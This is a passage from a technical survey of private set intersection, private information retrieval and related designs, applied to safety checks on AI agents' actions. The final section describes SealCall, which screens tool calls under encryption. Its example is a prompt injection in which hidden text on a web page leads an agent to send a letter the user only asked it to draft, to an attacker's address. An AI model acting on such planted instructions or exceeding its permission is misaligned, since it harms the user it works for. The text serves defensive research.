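Researchers have studied password checks more closely than any other lookup of this kind. Attackers who steal passwords from one site try them on other sites, because many people reuse passwords. A service that collects stolen passwords can warn their owners, but people shouldn't have to send it their current passwords, and the service shouldn't give its collection to anyone who asks.

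Have I Been Pwned, a public service that Firefox and the password manager 1Password use, addresses only the first concern. Checking a password works like a Safe Browsing query. The user's software sends the first 20 bits of the password's hash, and the service returns the 381 to 584 hashes on its list that begin with those bits. The list isn't secret, since anyone can download the hashes.

Google designed Password Checkup to address both. *Protecting accounts from credential stuffing with password breach alerting* (Thomas, Pullman and colleagues, 2019) describes this Chrome extension, which compared a user's login name and password, as a pair, with over 4 billion stolen pairs. It used the OPRF protocol with two additions. The first was Argon2, a deliberately slow hash that needs 256 megabytes of memory, which made testing guesses slow even for someone who had stolen the database. The second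 was to divide the 110 gigabytes of scrambled entries, too much for each user to download, into 65,536 slices according to the first two bytes of the slow hash. The extension sent the first two bytes of the hash of the user's pair along with its disguised value, and the server returned the matching slice, about 1.7 megabytes on average.

Nearly 670,000 people installed the extension in about four weeks. It checked 21 million logins, of which 1.5% used a stolen username and password, and 26% of its warnings led to a new password. The median check took 8.5 seconds, and one in ten took more than 18. People could keep browsing during a check, but an agent that had to wait this long before each action would be nearly useless.

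Most of that delay came from the slow in-browser hash and the download. The PSI calculation itself is quick. In Li and colleagues' own version of Google's protocol, the server's cryptographic step took 6 milliseconds and a whole check took 489 milliseconds. That would fit within Copilot Studio's one-second limit, with little time to spare.

Password Checkup cost about $0.19 per 1,000 checks to run, and 94% of that was for sending data. Thomas and colleagues calculated that shortening the prefix by one bit would nearly double both the cost and the network delay, because each slice would be twice as long.

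### How the prefix brings the leak back

PSI doesn't hide the two-byte prefix, which is sent outside the protocol. Thomas and colleagues estimated that 357,000 to 476,000 of the world's login pairs share each prefix. But some of these pairs are much more likely than others, because people tend to choose the same passwords.

Li and colleagues measured how much this matters. They simulated an attacker who had obtained a query, knew the login name of the person who sent it, and was trying to guess that person's password on another site. The prefix lets the attacker rule out every password that doesn't fit it. For people with no previously stolen passwords, they proved that

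$$\mathrm{Adv}_{\text{prefix}}(q) \le \mathrm{Adv}(q \cdot |B|)$$

where $\mathrm{Adv}(q)$ is the attacker's best chance of success within $q$ guesses and $|B|$ is the number of possible prefixes. With Google's 65,536 prefixes, ten guesses can be worth up to 655,360 guesses made without the prefix. The simulation showed how much of this advantage an attacker would get in practice:

| What the attacker knows besides the login name | Guessed in 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
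|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.7% | 1.5% | 2.9% | 5.8% |
| 16-bit prefix (Password Checkup) | 17.9% | 33.4% | 47.3% | 59.7% |
| 20-bit prefix (Have I Been Pwned) | 32.9% | 49.5% | 62.5% | 71.1% |
| Slice number under the remedy for password-only lists | 0.7% | 1.5% | 2.9% | 8.0% |

The column for ten tries is probably the most realistic, because many sites lock an account after about that many failures. An anonymity set of more than 357,000 pairs therefore left a third of these passwords open to guessing.

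The attacker has to know whose query it is, so a relay would reduce the risk. The table also counts only login attempts, not the computing needed to work out which passwords fit a prefix. With Google's slow hash, that takes a lot of computing, and the attacker has to start again for each login name.

As a remedy for lists of login pairs, both research groups proposed computing the prefix from the login name alone. The prefix then doesn't help anyone guess the password, as long as the login name and password are unrelated. In tests by Li and colleagues, this change added only 28 milliseconds to a check. But it reveals more about the login name, since only about 60,000 names share each prefix. Google's researchers said in 2019 that they planned to switch to this design.

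A service that stores passwords without login names can't do the same. For this case, Li and colleagues proposed putting common passwords into many slices and rare ones into few, so that the choice of slice reveals little about the password. The last row of the table shows the result when they tuned the scheme for attackers with up to 100 guesses. Each check needed 558 kilobytes of data, compared with 32 for Have I Been Pwned. The protection weakens if someone checks the same password repeatedly and the software picks a new slice each time, so the software has to save its choice.

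A hostname check has no login name to use instead, so its prefix would have to come from the hostname itself. The prefix could be shorter than the 4 bytes Safe Browsing uses. With 271 million domain names, about 4,100 would share each 2-byte prefix. If a blocklist had 16,777,216 entries, each of the 65,536 prefixes would cover about 256 of them, or about 7 kilobytes. But a well-known clinic would still be easy to guess among 4,100 mostly obscure names.

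### What the answers give away

PSI protects everything except its result, and a party that collects enough results can learn a lot from them. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (Guo, Han and colleagues, 2022) examines protocols that tell an organisation how many items it shares with another but not which ones. Repeated runs let an attacker identify an average of between 2.0 and 72.7 members of the other set, depending on the scenario. In a simulation of COVID-19 contact tracing, 135 runs revealed 25.9 tokens belonging to infected patients. The attacker did better when people with certain features were more likely to be in the set.

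*Beyond the Output* (Raguso, Falzon and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker that obeys the protocol but chooses its inputs carefully. It argues that this kind of leak comes from the function the parties agreed to compute, so a more secure protocol for the same function wouldn't stop it. The paper examines related protocols, including one that reveals the union of two sets but is supposed to hide which items both parties hold. Two runs were enough to recover those items. Query limits are a common defence, but some of the paper's attacks on a Meta protocol for matching records needed only one run. Those attacks used extra information that the protocol reveals to save time.

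In an ordinary lookup, the client can always find out whether a specific item is on the list, because answering that question is the service's purpose. Slow hashes and query limits only make it harder to test millions of items.

The service can choose its inputs too. Goel, Miao and colleagues (2026) point out in *PICS* that even protocols designed to withstand malicious parties let each party use any set it likes. Someone who had taken over a password-checking service could add passwords that had never leaked. If they could also watch a user's accounts, they could learn something from a sudden password change. A service that checks agents' actions could add a harmless clinic to its list, but it would gain less than with hash prefixes. It doesn't receive the result of an OPRF lookup, so it would learn nothing unless it could see what the agent did next.

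### Apple's plan to match photos

In August 2021 Apple announced a system in which the service, not the user, would learn about matches. Apple wanted to detect known child sexual abuse material (CSAM) among the photos that people uploaded to iCloud Photos, its online photo storage. Decentralized Thoughts' *The Private Set Intersection (PSI) Protocol of the Apple CSAM Detection System* (2021) describes the protocol as a new, threshold variant of PSI. It would have worked as follows:

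1. Apple includes a scrambled list of image hashes in its operating system, with the same list for every user.

2. When somebody uploads a photo, their device computes a perceptual hash, a fingerprint designed to stay the same if the image is resized or cropped. The device uses this and the scrambled list to create an encrypted "safety voucher", which contains a low-resolution copy of the photo. It can't tell whether the photo matched.

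3. Apple's servers can decrypt an account's matching vouchers only if their number exceeds a threshold, initially 30. They can't decrypt the others.

4. Apple's staff look at the decrypted copies. If these show CSAM, they disable the account and report it to a child safety organisation.

The user's device must not learn how many photos matched. Bhowmick, Boneh and colleagues (2021) explain in *The Apple PSI System* that someone could otherwise add test images, see whether the count changed, and so learn what was on the list.

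When an account is below the threshold, the servers still learn which vouchers appear to match. Devices therefore create fake matches, so that Apple can't tell which matches are real or how many there are. Apple (2021) claimed in a review of the system that its servers would "learn nothing" about the photos in such an account. The formal definition by Bhowmick and colleagues is slightly weaker, because the servers do learn which photos definitely don't match.

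Apple also tried to limit false accusations. It compared 100 million harmless photos with the list and found three false matches. It then assumed a much worse rate of one in a million and chose the threshold so that the chance of wrongly flagging any given account would be below one in a trillion. The arithmetic is plausible if errors are independent, since at the assumed rate an account with five million photos would have about a one in 35 trillion chance of 30 or more false matches. But people often take many nearly identical photos, and if a perceptual hash falsely matches one, it may falsely match the rest too, so the human review would have mattered in such cases.

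### The dispute over a secret list

The main objection was that the list might contain other material. MacRumors' *Apple Outlines Security and Privacy of CSAM Detection System in New Document* (2021) reported that security researchers and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, feared that governments could use the system for mass surveillance. The cryptography would not prevent this, because it guarantees only that Apple learns about no photos except those that match the list, whatever is on it. Users can't read the list to check for, say, a political cartoon.

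Apple responded that it would use only hashes supplied by at least two child safety organisations under different governments. It would publish a fingerprint of the list that users could compare with the one on their device, and outside auditors could confirm that the list came only from those organisations. Apple also promised to refuse any request to add other images. It said that even if such images got onto the list, Apple's reviewers would see that they weren't CSAM and would not report the account.

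These safeguards would have made it hard to change the list secretly or to give one person a special version. They protect less against governments that work together, since two governments could each pressure an organisation in their own country. The reviewers guard against false reports, but they have to look at the user's photos before they can reject a match. And a law could force Apple to break its promise. According to Goel and colleagues, the controversy eventually ended the project.

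Some researchers have since tried to give the public better ways to check such a list. Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer (2023), in *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching*, developed protocols for three kinds of proof:

- **Approval.** Outside groups can certify that they approve the list, and anyone can verify this. The public then has to trust those groups.
- **Absence.** The service can prove that a particular lawful image is not on the list without revealing what is. This helps only with images that somebody thinks to ask about.
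- **Notification.** Users eventually find out if the system wrongly matched their photos. This exposes mistakes, but only after they have happened.

Scheffler and colleagues acknowledge that technology alone can't fully resolve whether the public should trust the list or the software that uses it.

Goel and colleagues address the narrower risk that a service uses different lists for different people. In their design, the service first publishes a 32-byte commitment, a fingerprint that ties it to one list. Each time it runs PSI, it must prove that it hasn't added anything to that list. For sets of about 65,000 to 17 million items, this sent 1.57 to 2.04 times as much data as the protocol they built on and took 1.22 to 1.98 times as long. A service that answers lookups, like a password checker, could still leave entries out for some users, though a service that receives the matches, as Apple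 would have, could not. The commitment also doesn't show that the original list was proper, so someone would still have to inspect or vouch for it.

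## Private information retrieval

Private information retrieval (PIR) lets a client fetch one entry from a server's database without revealing to the server which one. Unlike PSI, it doesn't keep the rest of the list secret from the client, so it suits lists of dangerous URLs that don't need to be secret but are too large or change too often to keep on the user's machine.

### What PIR hides

The simplest private lookup is to download the whole database and search it locally, which Educated Guesswork's *ELI15* uses as its baseline. A useful PIR scheme has to send less data than that and reveal no more. Mahdavi, Diaa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *ZipPIR*, give a standard definition of privacy, which in simplified form is

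$$\left|\Pr[\mathcal{A}(q_i)=1]-\Pr[\mathcal{A}(q_j)=1]\right|\le\varepsilon$$

Here $q_i$ and $q_j$ are queries for any two entries, $\mathcal{A}$ is any program the server could realistically run to tell them apart, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number. A hash prefix narrows the possibilities to a few thousand URLs, and the service can then guess the most popular one. A PIR query doesn't narrow them at all, so it hides a lookup of a well-known clinic's URL as well as it hides a lookup of an obscure one's.

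PIR may let the client see more than it asked for. Apple warns developers about this asymmetry in the notes to its encryption library, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces. *Practical Keyword SPIR with Lightweight Clients* (Li, Liu and Yi, 2026) presents a variant that also protects the list, tested on databases of up to about four million entries.

Basic PIR fetches an entry by its position, but an agent's software has only a URL and doesn't know where on the list that URL would be. Keyword PIR solves this, for example with a hash table, where a hash of the URL gives the position to look up. *Call Me By My Name* (Celi and Davidson) instead stores the list in a compact filter from which the client can reconstruct an entry.

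### A lookup with two servers

The first PIR schemes, which Chor, Goldreich, Kushilevitz and Sudan published in 1995, used several servers with identical copies of the database. A simple version needs only coin flips. In this example, the database holds a 1 for each dangerous hostname and a 0 for each harmless one:

| Slot | Hostname | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | fake-bank.example | 1 |
| 2 | library.example | 0 |
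| 3 | clinic.example | 0 |
| 4 | free-prizes.example | 1 |

The clinic user's software wants the value in slot 3.

1. It flips a coin for each slot and selects the slots that come up heads, say 1 and 4. It sends this selection to server A.

2. It changes its choice for slot 3 only. Slot 3 wasn't in the selection, so the software adds it and sends "1, 3, 4" to server B.

3. Each server adds up the values in the slots it received and replies 0 if the total is even or 1 if it is odd. Server A gets 1 + 1 = 2 and replies 0. Server B gets 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 and also replies 0.

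4. The two selections differ only in slot 3, so the replies differ only if slot 3 holds a 1. They are the same, so the clinic isn't on the list.

If the software had been looking up slot 4 and the coins had fallen the same way, server B would have received only slot 1 and replied 1. The replies would then have differed, which would have shown that free-prizes.example was dangerous.

Server A receives only the results of fair coin flips. So does server B, because reversing the result of one fair flip leaves heads and tails equally likely. Each server is equally likely to receive any of the 16 possible selections, whichever slot the client wants, so no amount of computing power would let it identify the slot from the selection it receives.

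The scheme loses its privacy if the servers share the selections they received, because the selections differ only in the slot being looked up. *One Server for the Price of Two* (Henzinger, Hong and colleagues, 2023) calls the security of such schemes brittle for this reason. The second server also needs an up-to-date copy of the list. For Safe Browsing, Google would have to share its full list with an independent organisation and keep both copies identical as entries change every few minutes.

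A server can also send a false reply. *Two-Server Private Information Retrieval in Sublinear Time and Quasilinear Space* (Henzinger and Ragavan, 2025) defines privacy so that it holds even if one server is malicious, but guarantees a correct answer only if both are honest. In the example, either server could reverse the verdict by reversing its reply, though without learning which hostname was affected.

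### One server and an encrypted question

In 1997 Kushilevitz and Ostrovsky showed that private information retrieval could work with a single server by using homomorphic encryption, which lets a server compute on data it cannot read. Educated Guesswork explains the method with a small grid. The four values above fit into one with slots 1 and 2 in the top row and slots 3 and 4 in the bottom row.

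The clinic is in the left column. The software sends an encrypted 1 for that column and an encrypted 0 for the other, written $E(1)$ and $E(0)$. The server multiplies each row by these values and adds up the results:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}E(1)\\E(0)\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\cdot E(1)+0\cdot E(0)\\0\cdot E(1)+1\cdot E(0)\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}E(1)\\E(0)\end{pmatrix}$$

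The software decrypts the reply and gets 1 and 0, the two values in the left column. The 0 belongs to slot 3, so the clinic isn't on the list. The 1 shows that fake-bank.example, which the software wasn't checking, is dangerous.

The server can't tell which column the client requested because each encryption includes fresh randomness, so an encrypted 1 looks no different from an encrypted 0. This protection depends on the encryption being hard to break, whereas the two-server scheme depends on the servers not sharing the client's queries with each other.

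For a list of 16,777,216 entries, the grid would have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. The client would send 4,096 encrypted values and receive 4,096 back, instead of downloading the whole list. But each encrypted value is much larger than the number it encrypts, and the server has to process every entry on the list.

### Why the server reads the whole list

If a server answered a query without reading some entry, its operator would know that the client hadn't asked for that entry. Answering a query privately therefore requires reading the whole database, unless somebody does part of the work in advance.

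SimplePIR, the main scheme in the paper by Henzinger and colleagues, still reads everything but makes the work per entry very cheap. The client's query is

$$q = As + e + \Delta u$$

where $u$ is a column of zeros with a single 1 for the wanted position, $\Delta$ is a large scaling factor, $A$ is a public table of random numbers, $s$ is the client's secret key and $e$ is a set of small random errors. All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a fixed number. Without the errors, the server could use ordinary algebra to test which $u$ fitted the query. The server multiplies the query by its database $D$:

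$$Dq = (DA)s + De + \Delta Du$$

The client needs $Du$, the column it selected. If it has $DA$, it can subtract $(DA)s$ and round off the small term $De$. Since $DA$ doesn't depend on the query, the server can compute it once and give every client the same copy, which the researchers call a hint. The server therefore does most of the heavy computation before any client sends a query.

Other schemes avoid reading the whole database at query time but need more preparation. In one called Piano, the client must first stream the entire database, as Mahdavi and colleagues point out. A client that can stream an entire blocklist could often just keep it. In another approach, the server stores a specially prepared version of the database. Henzinger and colleagues considered the storage this needed impractically large in 2023, but Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have since reported an average of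 21 milliseconds per query in *Towards Making Doubly-Efficient PIR Practical*.

### What private lookups cost

Kogan and Corrigan-Gibbs (2021), in *Private Blocklist Lookups with Checklist*, tested PIR on the task that Safe Browsing performs. They modified Firefox to send its lookups to two servers that must not collude. Neither server received any part of a URL's hash, and with some preparation, neither had to read the whole list for each query. Their published code also handles changes to the list, which can invalidate what a client has prepared.

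Checklist needed 3.3 times as much communication and 9.8 times as much server computation as ordinary Safe Browsing, but an ordinary lookup takes very little computing to begin with. Its total server costs were 6.7 times lower than they would have been with the best earlier two-server scheme. Finding a second organisation to run the other server might be harder than paying for it.

Single-server schemes remove that obstacle, and they have become much faster since 2023. Researchers usually report speed as the size of the database divided by the time to answer one query, so a server that processes 10 gigabytes a second needs a tenth of a second to answer a query on a one-gigabyte database. Before SimplePIR, the fastest single-server scheme for short records processed about a quarter of a gigabyte a second.

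| Scheme | Test database | Client downloads in advance | Data per query | Server speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimplePIR (2023) | 1 GB | 121 MB | 242 KB | 10 GB/s per core |
| DoublePIR (2023) | 1 GB | 16 MB | 345 KB | 7.4 GB/s per core |
| YPIR (2024) | 32 GB | Nothing | 2.5 MB | 12.1 GB/s per core |
| ZipPIR (2026) | 1 GB | Nothing | Over 527 KB | 3 GB/s |

SimplePIR runs close to the maximum speed at which the test machine could read memory, about 12.4 gigabytes a second per core. The table is not a ranking of the schemes, because speed depends on the size of the database and of each record. ZipPIR has a lower figure here than YPIR, but it was at least 20% faster when Mahdavi and colleagues ran both on the same machine.

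SimplePIR's weakness for URL checks is the hint. Suppose a list has 16,777,216 entries of 16 bytes each, or about 268 megabytes. Scaling SimplePIR's figures to this size gives a hint of about 66 megabytes and about 121 kilobytes of traffic per query. A page whose address has eight variants would need eight queries, or about one megabyte. After some 200 pages, the client would have transferred as much data as if it had downloaded the whole list. Downloading the list would hide the queries completely without cryptography.

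The hint also goes out of date when the list changes. *Collusion Resistant DNS With Private Information Retrieval* (2025) concludes that private lookups of websites' network addresses work best with a single server and clients that store nothing, because with SimplePIR every user needs an update whenever the database changes.

Recent work has therefore concentrated on removing the hint, which for SimplePIR was 724 megabytes on a 32-gigabyte database. Menon and Wu's YPIR needs no hint and was nearly as fast as SimplePIR on that database, but it sent 2.5 megabytes per query instead of 1.5. *InsPIRe* (Mahdavi, Patel and colleagues, 2025) cut YPIR's communication by up to half and raised its speed by up to a quarter. With ZipPIR, the client sends 400 bytes once, and the server can then prepare for later queries in its idle time, even after the list changes. However, the server must store about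 120 kilobytes for each query it expects from each client.

Graphics cards have made a larger difference on the server's side. In *GPIR*, Ji, Choi and colleagues (2026) ran a different single-server scheme on an RTX 5090, a card made for gaming PCs. With a one-gigabyte database, the card answered about 710 queries a second when it processed 32 clients' queries together, and 186 when it processed them one at a time. Two cards answered 959 a second. These figures exclude network time.

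If the clinic user's agent opened ten pages and checked all eight variants of each, it would send 80 queries. One card could handle about nine such tasks a second. A large service would want far fewer queries per page, and a small filter on the user's device can reduce them.

### Apple's URL filter

With iOS 26 and the matching version of macOS, Apple introduced an interface that lets developers block web addresses across a whole device. Apple's *Filter and tunnel network traffic with NetworkExtension* suggests using it for parental controls and in schools and businesses. The developer supplies the list of addresses to block, but the operating system checks addresses against it, so the developer's app never sees which ones the user opens.

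The device first checks the address against a Bloom filter, a compact summary of the list. The filter is a row of bits that all start at 0. For each address on the list, several hash functions each pick a position in the row, and the developer sets those bits to 1. The device uses the same hash functions to find the positions for the address it is checking. If any of those bits is 0, the address can't be on the list. If they are all 1, the address may be on the list, or other entries may have set those bits.

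A check then runs as follows:

1. An app requests a page, and the system breaks its address into shorter variants.

2. The system looks up each variant in the Bloom filter. If none of them matches, the page loads and nothing leaves the device.

3. If a variant matches, the system encrypts a PIR query with a key that stays on the device. It attaches an anonymous Privacy Pass token and sends the query through an OHTTP relay that Apple runs.

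4. The developer's server computes an encrypted answer without being able to read the query or the result.

5. The device decrypts the answer and blocks the page if the address is on the list.

text/plain's *First Look* (2025) notes how closely this resembles Safe Browsing, with its local list and occasional questions to a server. The main difference is that the developer's server receives an encrypted query, whereas Google's server receives a hash prefix.

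Apple's *NEURLFilterManager* gives an example address that produces 48 variants, so the size of the Bloom filter matters. With 10 bits per entry, about 0.8% of unlisted addresses match by accident, and a harmless page with 48 variants would cause at least one query about a third of the time. With 20 bits per entry, it would do so about one time in 300. For a list of ten million URLs, the larger filter would take 25 megabytes instead of 12.5.

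Andrey Meshkov, the technology chief of the ad-blocking company AdGuard, reviews the interface from a developer's point of view in *Apple's attempt at system-wide filtering API*. He puts a query at around 30 kilobytes and a lookup at over 100 milliseconds even in ideal conditions. An agent could tolerate that delay if few pages caused a query. The developer can update the Bloom filter at most once every 45 minutes, which is too slow for phishing sites that last less than ten minutes. A fresher list on the server wouldn't help, because an address missing from the filter never reaches the server.

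Apple states in its presentation that neither its own servers nor the developer's have access to the content of a request or the user's identity. Meshkov identifies two weak points in that claim. To save computing time, a developer can split the database into shards, and the device tells the server which shard to search. Using more shards speeds up answers but reveals more about what the device is looking up. In *What is the optimal number of records per shard?*, a developer with ten million URLs asks for advice on this choice on Apple's forum. Meshkov wants Apple to set a minimum shard size.

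The Bloom filter makes small shards riskier. Most harmless pages never cause a query, so a query probably concerns a listed address. If the shard contains only one, the shard number alone may reveal it to the server. The clinic user has more protection, since a visit to a harmless clinic's page that matched the filter by accident would look like a visit to a different address.

Meshkov is also concerned that the developer both issues the anonymous tokens and runs the server that accepts them. Apple's relay hides users' network addresses, but the developer could still try to match tokens to users by timing.

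The interface gives developers almost no information about what it blocks. Apple has added a way to report blocked addresses, but an Apple engineer confirms in *Using URL Filter + Packet Tunnel Provider for blocked URL statistics* that it works only on supervised devices, which an organisation manages. The engineer tells a developer who wants these statistics from ordinary users that collecting them is incompatible with Apple's privacy goals. If the clinic user had a supervised phone from their employer, the encryption would hide their browsing from the filter's server, but the phone could still report any blocked page.

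Apple had already used PIR elsewhere. *Announcing Swift Homomorphic Encryption* describes a feature in iOS 18 that identifies callers without showing the server their phone numbers. Apple also made its code public, so other companies can run compatible servers.

### Meta's link check in Messenger

Messenger encrypts messages so that Meta can't read them or check the links inside them. By default, the app uses models on the user's device to look for dangerous links. An optional setting, Advanced Browsing Protection, also checks each link the user clicks against a list of millions of websites. In March 2026 Meta explained how this works.

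Meta couldn't send the list to users' phones because the list is too large and changes too often, and because attackers could use it to avoid detection. Meta therefore needed to protect both users' queries and the list. It started with an existing design that resembles Google's Password Checkup, which uses an OPRF and divides the list into slices, which Meta calls buckets.

An entry for a whole site has to match every page on it, so for a link to example.com/a/b/index.html, the app must look for four possible entries: example.com, example.com/a/, example.com/a/b/, and the full address.

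If the app queried each variant of a link separately, it would name up to four buckets. When one query reveals $B$ bits and a link has $P$ variants, the server learns up to $P \times B$ bits. Meta's bucket identifiers are two bytes long, so $B$ is 16 and four variants could reveal 64 bits, more than the 46 bits needed to give each of 60 trillion URLs its own number. Safe Browsing has the same weakness when it sends several prefixes for one page.

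Meta's first remedy was to choose the bucket from the domain alone, which would put all four variants in one bucket and reveal only 16 bits to the server. But some domains, such as link-shortening services, have a huge number of dangerous links, which would all go in the same bucket. The server has to pad every bucket to the same length, because the size of a reply could otherwise reveal its bucket, so every reply would be as large as the largest bucket.

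**The ruleset.** Meta solved this with a set of rules that tells the app when to use more of the address. The server starts by sorting all entries by domain. It finds the largest bucket and the most common domain in it, then adds a rule that splits up that domain by including one or more parts of the path. It repeats this until every bucket is small enough. The app downloads the finished rules and applies them to each link:

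1. It hashes "example.com" and looks for the first 8 bytes of the hash in the ruleset. Suppose it finds a rule with the number 2.

2. It adds the next two parts of the path and hashes "example.com/a/b".

3. It looks in the ruleset again and finds no rule for this hash, so it stops.

4. It uses the first two bytes of the last hash as the bucket identifier.

A clinic's domain would probably have no rule, so every page on its site would lead to the same bucket. The identifier would then not reveal which treatment the user was reading about.

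The app sends the bucket identifier and a disguised oblivious pseudorandom function (OPRF) value for each variant of the link. It adds dummy values to bring the total to a fixed number, so the server can't tell how many parts the link's path has. The server applies its key to these values and returns them with the bucket's contents, which it has scrambled with the same key. The app removes the disguise from the returned values and checks for a match itself, so the server never learns the verdict.

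The bucket identifier, like any two-byte prefix, is still a clue to the domain, because a well-known clinic might stand out among the domains that share it. Meta therefore tries to hide the identifier from its own staff and systems.

The app hides the bucket identifier by encrypting it for a trusted execution environment (TEE), which Meta builds with AMD's SEV-SNP. Before sending anything, the app checks an attestation report that identifies the software inside the TEE and contains the encryption key. An entry in a public log is meant to stop Meta from showing different users different versions of the software. When Meta published its explanation, it had not yet released the material that outside researchers would need to examine the software.

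Even if the memory is encrypted, somebody who controls the machine could watch which parts of it the program reads. If the program read only bucket 5,000, the observer would know the user had asked for that bucket. The straightforward solution is to read every bucket for each request and return only one. Meta keeps several copies of the database in memory so that one machine can do this for several users at once.

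A faster solution is oblivious RAM (ORAM), a family of methods that make a program's pattern of memory reads independent of the data it is looking up. Meta uses one called Path ORAM, which arranges the data in a tree and assigns each bucket to a random path from the root to a leaf. To fetch a bucket, the program reads the whole path, reassigns the bucket to a new random path, and writes everything back re-encrypted. An observer sees a different random path each time, even if two users ask for the same bucket. In a tree with 65,536 leaves, a path has only 17 points, so the program reads far less than the whole database.

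Finally, the app sends its request through another company's OHTTP relay.

| Party | What it can see | What the design hides from it |
|---|---|---|
| The relay | The user's address and the time of each request | The link, the bucket and the verdict |
| Meta's systems outside the TEE | The time of each request and the disguised values | The user's address, the link, the bucket and the verdict |
| The program inside the TEE | The bucket identifier | The user's address, the link and the verdict |
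| The user's device | The ruleset, one scrambled bucket and the verdict | The readable list |

These layers protect against different failures. If the relay and Meta shared their records, they could work out who had clicked a link and when, but not which bucket the app had named. Somebody who broke into the TEE would get bucket identifiers without addresses. Connecting a person to a bucket would require both failures, and even then the OPRF would hide the exact link.

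Fully encrypted PIR could hide the bucket without special hardware. Meta considered lattice-based schemes, the family that includes SimplePIR, and called them a promising future direction, but judged that they weren't yet practical enough to let it do without buckets at its scale. It published no figures to support this judgement, and the graphics-card results from the following month suggest that these schemes may be getting closer to practical. The one-gigabyte test by Ji and colleagues used 65,536 records of 16 kilobytes each, exactly as many records as Meta's identifiers allow. But a service with as many users as Messenger might need many graphics cards, and Meta would still need the OPRF or something like it to keep its list secret.

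### What a perfect lookup leaves open

If a service could run PIR without shards, buckets or special hardware, it would receive the clinic user's queries without learning that they concerned clinics. Linking several queries to the same person would also do much less harm, since the service couldn't infer a purpose from queries it couldn't read. The service could still learn from the number and timing of the queries, from what the agent did next, and from its own control over the list.

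Ten queries in a minute may show that an agent is working and roughly how many pages it has opened. A client can hide this by always sending the same number of queries. *PILLAR* (2026), a system that lets language models search documents privately, does this in its last two rounds of queries, where public settings fix the number whatever the user has asked. Meta's fixed number of OPRF values serves the same purpose for a single link. To hide whether the agent is active at all, the client would have to send a steady flow of dummy queries, even when the user is asleep.

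A local filter makes most queries unnecessary, but it weakens this kind of protection because each remaining query reveals that something matched the filter. As with Safe Browsing's prefixes, whoever builds the filter decides which pages trigger a query. The narrower the filter, the more a single query reveals, however well encryption hides its content. To avoid this, the device would have to query the server about every page, losing the savings that make the system practical.

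The agent's behaviour after the check can also reveal the answer. An internet provider that sees a query followed by a connection to a clinic's website can guess what the query was about. If the agent instead stops and its operator receives an error report, the report may name the page.

PIR doesn't guarantee that the server is honest either. A server could leave out a dangerous site, wrongly list a harmless clinic, or use different lists for different users. It can't adapt its answer to a query it can't read, but it can give a wrong answer and watch whether the agent tries again or reports a fault, which may reveal something about the query. A PIR service would need a safeguard comparable to the list commitments that Goel and colleagues designed for PSI.

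No company appears to have documented using PIR for an AI agent's safety checks. Apple's interface comes closest, because it covers every app on the device that loads pages through Apple's standard networking software. Apple's *URL filters* says that other apps can ask the system for a verdict before they open an address. If the clinic user had installed such a filter, an agent running on their phone could benefit from it without its maker doing anything. An agent that browses from its operator's servers would not benefit, because its requests don't pass through the phone's filter.

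## Judging a whole action without showing it to the service

Private lookups work only when a service can list the dangerous items in advance. The service can't use a list to decide whether the clinic user's agent may send the letter to the employer, because that depends on what the user asked for. The user asked only for a draft, so sending the letter would exceed the agent's permission. Sending the same letter to the same address would be fine if the user had asked the agent to do so.

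The source of each detail also matters because, as Luo and colleagues note, an address in the user's instructions can mean something different from the same address in a tool's output. The agent has good reason to write to the personnel office's address if the user supplied it, but if the address came from hidden text on a clinic's page, the letter may be going to an attacker.

A check can weigh all this in three ways without letting an outside company read the letter:

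| Approach | Where the judgment happens | What can read the letter | What the user relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted computation | On the service's computers | Software on the user's side | The encryption, and an honest answer from the service |
| Sealed hardware | In a TEE on the service's computers | The classifier inside the TEE | The chip makers, the software in the TEE and the security of the building |
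| Local guard model | On the user's device or the operator's servers | The guard model, run by someone who already has the letter | The accuracy of a fairly small model |

### Comparing an encrypted action with unsafe examples

SealCall, which Luo and colleagues presented in October 2026, uses homomorphic encryption to judge tool calls. It divides the work among three domains, which different organisations can run. The agent runs in the execution domain. A trusted program called the controller runs in the user control domain, on the user's device or a host the user trusts. The controller can read everything, holds the only decryption key and decides whether a call goes ahead. The checking service runs in the audit service domain, receives only encrypted numbers and cannot release a call.

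If the agent proposes to send the letter, the check runs as follows:

1. The agent's software gives the controller the final tool call and the history of the task, and waits.

2. The controller keeps the user's request and the whole call. From the history, it keeps only short passages that contain a value from the call, such as the recipient's address, and notes where each passage came from. In the researchers' tests, this cut the text to 21.6% of its original length.

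3. A small language model on the user's side turns the text into a list of numbers, called an embedding. The controller adds other facts in numerical form, such as which tool the agent wants to use and whether each value in the call appears in the request, the history, both or neither. A trained formula condenses all this into a vector of 128 or 256 numbers.

4. The controller encrypts the vector and sends it to the service.

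5. The service compares it with the encrypted vectors of calls known to be unsafe, and returns encrypted similarity scores.

6. The controller decrypts the scores and blocks the call if the highest one reaches a set threshold.

The vector needs encryption because an embedding can reveal sensitive parts of the text it came from.

To compare two vectors, the service multiplies their matching numbers and adds up the results. The final score is

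$$s=\max_{1\le j\le K} z^\top p_j$$

where $z$ is the vector for the proposed call and $p_1$ to $p_K$ are the vectors for $K$ unsafe examples. Suppose the vectors had only two numbers, and the letter's was (0.6, 0.8). Its similarity to an unsafe example at (0.8, 0.6) would be 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96. Its similarity to another at (1, 0) would be 0.6. The final score would be 0.96, and with a threshold of 0.9 the controller would block the letter.

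SealCall's encryption scheme, CKKS, lets the service add and multiply encrypted decimals but introduces tiny errors. An error can change the verdict only if the score is extremely close to the threshold. The largest error in SealCall's scores was about 0.0000015. The researchers also ran other scoring methods under encryption, and in all 760 comparisons the verdict was the same as without encryption.

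An approval covers only the exact call that the controller saved before the check, and only while the task's state stays the same. The call stays blocked if the service's reply is late, missing or a repeat of an old one. SealCall passed all 36 tests of this mechanism.

### How accurate SealCall is

Luo and colleagues tested SealCall on 1,252 tool calls from two public benchmarks. In AgentDojo, outsiders plant instructions in the data an agent reads, and in AgentHarm, users themselves ask for something harmful. The set contained 717 safe calls and 535 unsafe ones. The researchers measured accuracy with the F1 score:

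$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

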